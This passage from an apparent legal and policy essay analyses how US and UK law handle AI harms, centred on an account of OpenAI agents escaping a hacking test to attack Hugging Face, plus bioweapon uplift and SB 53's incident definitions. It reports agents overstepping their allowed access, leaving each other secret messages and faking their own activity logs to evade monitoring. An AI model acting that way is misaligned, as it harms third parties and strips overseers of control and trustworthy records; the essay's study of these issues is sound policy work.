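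A company that suffers loss can sue under the Act, but only over a violation, so it has to prove the same mental state. The Act also expressly bars suits under it for negligent software design. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a court did apply the Act to an AI agent, a browser that shopped on Amazon for customers who had given it their passwords. According to Alston & Bird, the judge focused on the claim that the access had continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity therefore knew what its agent was doing, but that knowledge is missing at OpenAI. Amazon won an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal.

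*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 published in the Federal Register, requires the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order creates no new offence, and someone who "utilizes" an AI system to break into a computer already acts with a purpose.

No court had ruled on the question when Cohen and colleagues wrote in August. In October, experts and lawmakers were still debating whether to use the Act, the FTC's powers or a new law, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports a suit that seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' conduct. The company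 calls the suit meritless. Delaware's justice department has also served a subpoena, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

### The same gap in Britain

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence, in section 1, requires an intent to secure unauthorised access, which OpenAI does not appear to have had. The law firm says a new offence may be needed for negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm. It also expects that the next company in OpenAI's position will find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

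Section 3ZA of the British Act, which Parliament added in 2015, comes closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the American one. It covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. A person can therefore commit the offence even if no damage occurs. Recklessness about the damage is enough, and the maximum sentence in the most serious cases is life. But the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised, and an engineer who starts a permitted test does not have that knowledge.

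### A defence that California removed

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in a civil suit that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, enacted by AB 316, took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which the kind of defence the bill would bar had succeeded.

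However, AB 316 does not create a new right to sue. If a statute barred drivers from blaming their brakes, an injured pedestrian would still have to prove that the driver was at fault. Similarly, according to the committee's analysis, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would exclude all evidence about an AI system's behaviour, but the final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

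The main dispute in a case like Hugging Face's would probably be over foreseeability. In a California court, OpenAI could not argue that its models acted on their own, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted what they did. A plaintiff would respond by citing the warnings from May and June. The statute covers only civil suits, so it does not help prosecutors.

The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell justified the law in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) by citing cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, and one of the law's two sponsors was the Children's Advocacy Institute. But its text is not specific to children, and it applies equally to a hacked company and to the bereaved families in Scenario C. In this case, concern about identifiable victims produced a modest rule that also covers loss of control.

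### Whether autonomy leaves nobody responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it. The maker of a machine that learns cannot reliably do either, so blaming the maker seems unfair, and there is nobody else to blame. Robert Sparrow argued similarly in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when an autonomous weapon kills, the programmer and the commander did not choose the killing, and it makes no sense to punish the robot.

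These arguments are strongest against blame for the particular act, but they don't show that nobody is responsible for creating the danger. Someone who keeps a tiger in a flat can't predict whom it will bite, but can predict that keeping it there is dangerous. OpenAI could not have known that its models would pick Hugging Face, yet somebody decided how to contain them, which alarms to take seriously and when to resume the tests. The gap in responsibility remains only when a developer took every reasonable precaution and still lost control. In that case it may be right that nobody goes to prison, but the victims would still need compensation.

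Some writers would fill the gap by changing who can be sued. Above the Law mentions a proposal by Mark Fenwick and Stefan Wrbka to give models a kind of corporate personhood, with an insurance policy funded by developers and users. The committee's analysis of AB 316 quotes Michael Duffy's warning that this approach could let the companies that profit from AI escape liability for what it does. An insurance pool large enough to pay victims would weaken that objection, but insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

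*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, would instead attribute the model's conduct to the company. Where liability depends on intent, the court would consider whether the AI had it, so OpenAI itself would legally have hacked Hugging Face. This could supply the intent that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires, but it would be hard to defend as criminal law, since Mondaq notes that due process generally requires some form of personal blameworthiness.

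A rule that makes a developer's liability depend on its model's intent would also let the developer protect itself by telling every model that nothing it does is real. If Mythos 5 lacked a guilty mind, it was because Anthropic had mistakenly told it that it was offline. Strict liability for damages would avoid this problem because it requires no inquiry into the model's intent.

### An offence of losing control

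The second premise is therefore partly right. Crimes of misuse, such as hacking, publishing a sexual deepfake or building a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage crime under the Texas law, require a human with a guilty mind, and an AI system that acts on its own does not supply one. But several duties in harm-specific statutes apply without such a person. The 48-hour deadline for removing a deepfake applies regardless of who posted it, and SB 1119 penalises negligence as well as intent. The premise is wrong to equate fault with intent, since a law can require that someone was at fault without requiring that anyone wanted the harm.

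Ordinary criminal law already punishes some negligence even when nobody intended harm. The Clean Water Act punishes the negligent discharge of pollutants with up to a year in prison. In 2020 Pacific Gas and Electric, a California power company, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its badly maintained equipment. Manslaughter law might reach some versions of Scenario C in the same way, but only after people had died, and only if prosecutors could prove gross carelessness and causation.

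An offence that applied earlier would have to replace "intentionally accesses" with something a developer does or fails to do, such as running a system with certain abilities without adequate containment or monitoring. It would need to define those abilities by measurable results, such as scores on hacking tests, because developers must be able to tell in advance whether the law applies. If it applied only after a break-in, it would cover Scenario B, but to help prevent Scenario C it would have to apply to the danger itself, as reckless endangerment does.

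Which companies a statute reaches depends partly on the mental state it requires. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so it might reach OpenAI, whose staff knew of earlier escapes, but probably not Anthropic, which did not know that its test environment was online. It also favors companies that don't look for risks. Negligence would cover a company that should have checked, but it would also expose engineers to prosecution for honest mistakes. Gross negligence, meaning a serious departure from what a careful developer would do, seems the better compromise, perhaps with fines for the company and prison only for people who were reckless. The statute should also specify whose knowledge counts. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew things that, according to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp.

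Finally, it would have to avoid punishing developers for looking for dangers. They run these tests to find out what a model can do before releasing it, and Anthropic found its break-ins only because it went back through old records. If each discovery served only as evidence for a prosecutor, other companies would have good reason not to check their records. The Texas exemption for a company's own testing is too broad to copy, because it would also excuse a test that itself does the damage. A narrower exemption could protect developers that stop the test at the first sign of trouble and promptly tell the victims.

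## Help with biological weapons before any attack

In Scenario A, a person is trying to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help, and nobody is ill yet. Unlike the break-ins of 2026, this case involves a human who intends harm. American law punishes that person severely long before an attack, but it is much harder to apply to the company that runs the model.

### What counts as uplift

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with an AI model and what they could do without it, so the same answer can give one person a lot of uplift and another little or none. A virologist might save an afternoon by asking a chatbot for a method they could have looked up, while a beginner might get past a problem that would otherwise have ended the project. Uplift also depends on what else is available. If two companies' chatbots would give the same advice, neither adds much to what the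 other already offers, even though together they have made the advice easy to get.

Uplift is a matter of degree. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) assesses it by how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and none of these has a natural point at which help becomes dangerous. A law that depends on uplift therefore has to set a threshold, as drink-driving laws do for blood alcohol.

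### Whether current models give it

The largest trial in a real laboratory found no clear effect from AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half could use only the internet. The others also had the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

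Numbers that small cannot show that AI made no difference. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 parts of the work, though the overall advantage was not statistically significant. There is also reason to expect a different result today. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most.

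AI already clearly helps novices with biology tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, though they still got most of the answers wrong. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself a little more than tripled.

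A model that does well on virology tests may still give novices little help in the laboratory. Writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices who used models from the same year got little benefit from them in laboratory work. That gap may protect people less as models learn to do the work themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which measure how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own.

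Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it cannot give the same assurance about its current models. It also published five cases of scientists who had used Claude for work that could support a weapons programme, including research on bird flu and on viruses related to smallpox. In one case, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company counted about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days.

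None of these cases is a confirmed Scenario A. Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines. But the cases do show that the AI developer is in a position to notice such requests. Anthropic saw them because they passed through its own systems, and it is hard to think of anyone else who would have seen them all.

### Preparing a weapon is already a crime

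The main federal statute on biological weapons, section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies even if no one has been hurt. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* explains that the ban also covers delivery systems, including equipment specifically designed to spread an agent. Someone who builds such equipment for use as a weapon is therefore guilty even before growing any bacteria.

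Attempts, threats and conspiracies carry the same penalty. An attempt requires intent and a substantial step towards the crime. Buying equipment and growing cultures for a weapon would probably count as a substantial step, but asking a chatbot a few questions probably would not. A conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so someone who plots with only a chatbot has not committed conspiracy.

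Prosecutors do use these provisions. In 2014 a federal jury in Georgia convicted two members of a militia group of conspiring to make ricin, a poison found in castor beans, although they had poisoned nobody. A judge sentenced each of them to ten years in prison.

Section 175 contains a separate offence of knowingly possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant wanted a weapon. The maximum sentence is ten years.

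Licensing applies even earlier. Laboratories must register with the federal government before they can keep any of the most dangerous pathogens, which the regulations call select agents. The government vets the people who will have access and inspects the premises. Holding a listed pathogen without registration is a crime even if the owner intends no harm.

Congress began this system after a scare that injured no one. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Simply possessing the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors could only convict him of fraud for what he had told the supplier. The next year Congress passed an act that ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens and added attempts, threats and conspiracies to section 175.

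### A developer who does not know

All of this applies to the person making the weapon. The developer of the model that helped is in a different position because it normally does not know what that person is planning.

Section 175 punishes those who "knowingly" assist a foreign state or an organisation, but not those who help a lone individual. The general federal rule on accomplices would cover that help, but only if the helper intended the crime to succeed. The closest fit is a 1999 statute against teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction, since the model's role in Scenario A is roughly to explain and correct. But the teacher must intend the lesson to serve a violent federal crime or know that the pupil plans one.

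If a developer's staff read a user's conversations, understood the plan for a biological weapon and left the account open, prosecutors would have a serious case. More often an automated filter flags a conversation that no employee reads, and it is unsettled whether the company then knows anything in the legal sense. Because these crimes require knowledge, they also give a company no reason to look for such plans. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic blocked its suspicious users without any law requiring it.

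The pathogen rules contain a better model. Under the text on govinfo, a person who transfers a select agent commits a crime if they know the recipient is unregistered or have "reasonable cause to believe" it. A supplier who ignores obvious warning signs can therefore go to prison without knowing the recipient is unregistered or intending any harm. Congress could apply the same standard to AI companies by making it an offence to keep serving a user whom the company has reasonable cause to believe is making a weapon. This would be harder to apply than the pathogen rules, which cover a list of agents, because a question about viruses could come from a terrorist, a doctor or a worried parent.

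### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can send a sequence to a company that makes the DNA and ships it to them, or they can print it themselves on a benchtop machine. Screening means checking the sequence against those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verifying the customer's identity.

Nucleic acid screening began without an attack. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002, which showed what the technology could do, and private companies had developed screening software for voluntary use by the mid-2000s. In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences, and in 2025 it ordered a revision of that policy.

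The replacement came on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, gives the fullest account of it. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

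It does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, and a future president could revise it. Two bipartisan bills would go further. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. Its provisions include audits, customer checks and civil penalties of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse if they are not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

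These rules show that harm-specific law can apply before any injury or wrongful act. Like a deepfake law, they address essentially one danger, yet they apply to every order from a covered buyer, including the harmless ones. A certified supplier that skips the check breaks them even if all its customers are cancer researchers.

The statute requiring registration of dangerous pathogens has been in force for decades and applies before anyone falls ill. A sceptic can fairly object that the screening policy is not a statute and that Congress has not passed the bills. Given the registration statute, this objection shows a political difficulty, since even a measure with support from both parties and from the industry it would regulate has yet to pass.

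### Guarding the material and leaving the model alone

The rules on DNA and pathogens do not regulate the AI model. In Scenario A the model would go on explaining and correcting, and the company would have no new duty. AI companies like this approach, perhaps because screening costs them nothing and puts the burden on another industry. FAI, a think tank, helped organise an open letter in June, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories.

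Screening orders can still be a good idea, because a weapon maker needs both knowledge and material, and blocking either one stops the attack. Material is also easier to control, since a company can refuse to ship a molecule, whereas an explanation can't be taken back once given. Screening also works whichever model gave the advice, including one that the user has downloaded and runs at home, where no company monitors its use.

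But controls on the material have gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it, and that the rules cover only new machines, leaving the many already in use open to misuse (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's digest of a report in *Science*). Screening would also do little about scientists who already have the organisms, as some in Anthropic's cases apparently did. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), sensibly treats general-purpose models, biological data, specialised AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate parts of prevention.

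Legislators could also impose the supplier's duties on AI developers, who would then have to check who is using their most capable biology features, refuse certain requests, report serious suspicions and keep records. Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily, but its experience shows why one company's choice is not enough. After it banned the operators of one platform in May, they returned within days and used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. A duty on all developers would help with models run by rival companies, but not with downloaded models. It would also intrude on privacy more than screening does, because people tell chatbots things they would never put in an order for DNA.

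### Proving that the help mattered

Most of the biology a chatbot can explain is in textbooks and journals. Legislators don't want to punish a company for repeating what a library book says, so a law on dangerous help may exempt public information, as California's SB 53 does. The objection is that this exemption leaves little for the law to cover. Each sentence the model wrote in Scenario A might be in print somewhere, and a prosecutor would then have to show that the model's selection, arrangement and corrections added something the person could not have found alone.

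Showing that a chatbot made a difference to a single defendant would be very hard. An eight-week laboratory trial of AI's effect on novices had 153 participants, and its result was still inconclusive. A court would have only one person, who might be lying, and could not observe what would have happened in the months before the arrest without the chatbot.

The difficulty mostly disappears if the law applies to the model instead of the conversation. Researchers can measure a model's average uplift before release, and a statute can base duties on the result without requiring proof that any particular user benefited. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the tests have to keep up with new models. The trial of mid-2025 models appeared in February 2026 and the reanalysis in November, by which time companies had replaced those models several times. A duty that began only after someone had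 proved serious uplift would nearly always come a model generation late. Requiring precautions until the developer can rule out serious uplift would be safer, and Anthropic has adopted roughly this position for its own models.

The exemption is also less of an obstacle for crimes that depend on intent. The 1999 statute on teaching has no exception for public information, because the teacher's purpose already distinguishes someone training a terrorist from a chemistry lecturer. But an AI company seldom intends to help terrorists.

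### From dangerous help to systems that act alone

Several of these ideas would also work for the undirected break-in in Scenario B. Legislators can punish preparation without waiting for an injury, require a licence for something dangerous, and hold a company to what it had reasonable cause to believe. They can also require reports to the authorities, which no frontier law required of OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. Nor does a rule have to depend on a list of forbidden things. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes how the White House in July replaced oversight built around a limited list of pathogens with restrictions based on the potential consequences of the research. That approach is closer to what a law on loss of control would need, since nobody can list in advance everything an escaped system might do.

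The crimes themselves apply poorly to Scenario B, because attempt, conspiracy and the ban on possessing pathogens for use as a weapon all require a person with a plan, and Scenario B has none. Checking customers doesn't help either when the developer is running its own system in its own test. There is also no supplier who could block the harm. The models that attacked Hugging Face needed an internet connection and some stolen passwords, and they didn't have to order either from a supplier.

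Proof would be easier, though. When an AI system carried out the whole attack itself, nobody has to work out how much it added to a human's abilities, and an exemption for public information is irrelevant to a break-in. Hugging Face had logged the attack, so a prosecutor or regulator would know in detail what the system had done and would lack only a law that made the developer answerable for it.

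## Writing catastrophic risk into a statute

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The law lists evasion of control among the dangers it covers, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Their conclusion depended on one definition, which legislators had narrowed shortly before they passed the bill.

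### Defining a harm that has not happened

The central term in SB 53 is "catastrophic risk". Under the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

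- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This is harm-by-harm drafting, because the legislators named particular dangers and attached duties to them. Congress did much the same with sexual deepfakes, except that none of the dangers here had yet produced a victim on that scale. A legislature that names harms one at a time can therefore also cover injuries that no one has yet suffered.

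SB 53's item on autonomous crime also avoids the guilty-mind problem that prosecutors would face over Hugging Face. The test is whether the model's conduct would be a crime if a human had done it. That is not perfectly clear, because theft requires intent, and the imagined human presumably has to share the model's aims. Cyberattacks avoid this difficulty because the definition lists them separately, but it does not define them.

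Evasion of control is the most unusual item on SB 53's list because it describes a condition of the AI system, not a kind of damage. A law on loss of control needs this kind of trigger, but SB 53 covers evasion only if it could foreseeably lead to a disaster above the statute's threshold.

If a criminal used a frontier model to attack a power grid and directed the attack personally, the attack would probably fit none of the three items. A cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and expert help counts only for the listed weapons. A July 2025 draft did cover models that help people carry out cyberattacks.

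SB 53 also exempts risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

The main duties in SB 53 apply even if a company's models have never hurt anyone. They cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), but the heavier ones apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments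 of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

### From a duty of care to a duty to disclose

SB 53 was a second attempt by the state senator Scott Wiener (not the Wiener who wrote *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*). His first, SB 1047, was a much stronger bill that passed in 2024. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a frontier model and to be able to shut it down. Developers would also have needed reasonable safeguards before release, subject to outside audits. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

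SB 1047 took its central idea from negligence law. A developer would have had a duty to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage, and the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law. The largest penalties, set as a share of the cost of training, would have applied only to a violation that had caused injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. So even SB 1047 relied partly on there being victims. But if there were none, the attorney general could still have tried to show an imminent threat or asked a court to order the company to change its conduct.

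Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and where they were heading. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he also argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* highlights another of his objections, that the bill applied stringent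 standards to even the most basic functions of AI.

The objection about size applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. The two bills differ mostly in how much they demand of those companies. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. When it announced the signing, the California Governor's Office (2025) described the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would also allow innovation to continue.

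Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that OpenAI was careless to resume its hacking tests on July 7, after its agents had escaped more than once, but would still have had to connect that carelessness to a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. SB 53 contains no general duty of care and sets no particular standard for safety plans, so a developer mainly has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk. A prosecutor who thinks a company behaved recklessly has to show that it broke a promise in its own plan.

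### How the injury requirement came back

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. These reports are where the requirement of a victim returned. The two analyses that the Assembly committee wrote, in July and September 2025, make it possible to compare the definitions:

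| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or steals or alters them | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
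| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always reportable | Reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The committee's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the narrowing of some incidents "to those that actually result in harm" among changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped outside audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. However, they widened the bill's scope by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports the final votes as 57 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate.

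So nothing about catastrophic risk forced the legislature to wait for injuries. Its July draft mostly did not wait for them, but the legislature gave that draft up in negotiations. Companies preferred the later version, probably because injuries are rare and fairly easy to recognise, whereas a duty to report every suspicious login to the servers that hold a model's weights could produce many reports, some of which might later embarrass the company.

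The enacted version delays most reports until after someone has been hurt, and the drawback is clearest when a model's weights are stolen. A thief who copied a frontier model and stripped out its safeguards might hurt nobody for months, and the authorities would most need to know about the theft during that time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the purpose of incident reports as letting governments intervene before an incident escalates into a catastrophe.

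The same reasoning affects whistleblowers. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the law protects only employees in critical safety roles, and only if the problem they report has already caused injury or death or points to a rogue AI. That somewhat understates the protection, because the September analysis also includes employees who reasonably believe that their company broke the law's disclosure rules, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. An OpenAI safety engineer worried about the June alarm might have qualified, but would first have had to judge whether an agent on an internal server posed such a danger.

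### The break-in, clause by clause

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of this definition. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was probably right, though the break-in came closer to meeting one of the four clauses than officials suggested.

The clause on model weights does not apply. The models copied credentials, data and code from Hugging Face, but nobody is known to have taken the weights of a frontier model, and the attack injured no one.

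The facts match SB 53's clause on catastrophic risk surprisingly well, except for the damage. OpenAI's models had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that nobody directed, which are two of the three things the law lists. But the harm was far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Loss of control also describes what happened, but the clause requires death or bodily injury. Under this wording, a developer must report an escaped model that breaks one person's arm, but not one that gets into a company's production systems. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim by any ordinary standard, but SB 53 does not count this kind of victim. The July 2025 draft, which included damage to money or property, would probably have covered the break-in, because Hugging Face had to pay people to investigate and repair its systems.

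The clause on deception is the one open to dispute. It exempts behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. ExploitGym is a hacking test, and OpenAI did not run it to find out whether the models would deceive OpenAI. On this reading, the exemption does not apply.

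The next step would be to show deception. Mission Local, drawing on a report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, describes agents that left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique against whoever monitors it. The report came out in late August, after Snow had given the state's view.

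The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and came nowhere near killing 50 people. A prosecutor could answer that a foreseeable billion-dollar incident would look just like this in its early stages, with hundreds of agents coordinating, hiding their tracks and attacking another company. A court could agree with either side. But the developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides not to report, it may never have to defend that decision, because nobody else knows about the incident.

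SB 53 does no better with Scenario A. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons, so a large developer has to explain in its plan how it deals with that danger. But if a company discovers a user trying to make a pathogen with its model's help, it doesn't have to report it until the attempt causes harm. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. In Scenario C the developer would have to report, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

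### Second thoughts in California

Wiener's view of the law changed over the summer. In July the senator told KQED that it was still strong and that the governor had needed a bill he would sign. By September Wiener told Mission Local that critics of the vetoed SB 1047 had been wrong and that the bill would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress at the time, which gave him a reason to press the point.

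Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own initiative or a critical failure of its developer's controls. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the break-in. A shutdown switch does not help a company that does not know its models have escaped, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until July 20, a week after it ended. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, considers audits more important, and an outside auditor might well have questioned the decision to continue testing.

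Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53, and that it "was designed to be updated". That is only partly true. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Those don't include the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the problem, so the legislature would have to change it on its own initiative. On the day of the hearing, the California Governor's Office (2026) accurately described SB 53 as requiring reports of "certain critical safety incidents".

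Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had signed the letter against SB 1047, stood by their opposition. Khanna said the federal government was the better regulator. That is a reasonable preference, but Congress had not passed a comparable law in the two years since the veto.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, it asked California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company proposed that developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

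Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one expert suspects OpenAI would also benefit, because new rules would hinder its competitors. The company has said that its safeguards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and smaller rivals might find such costs harder to absorb. The expert may be right, but this has little bearing on whether the rule is good, and SB 53 could limit the burden by applying the rule only to large developers.

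A more serious problem is that monitoring alone would not have stopped the attack. OpenAI got an alarm in June, but its on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. A useful amendment would also specify when a developer has to stop a run.

The legislative session ended on August 31, ten days after OpenAI's request. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom issued the order in September, reviving parts of the vetoed bill. An executive order cannot change a definition in a statute. According to WilmerHale, Newsom also signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for auditing AI. That system could eventually supply the auditors that legislators removed from SB 53.

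### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a broader definition of a reportable event than California's, but it was later dropped. Under the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) as it first passed in June 2025, a developer would have had to report events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been hurt. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists these events, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the escape of model weights, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

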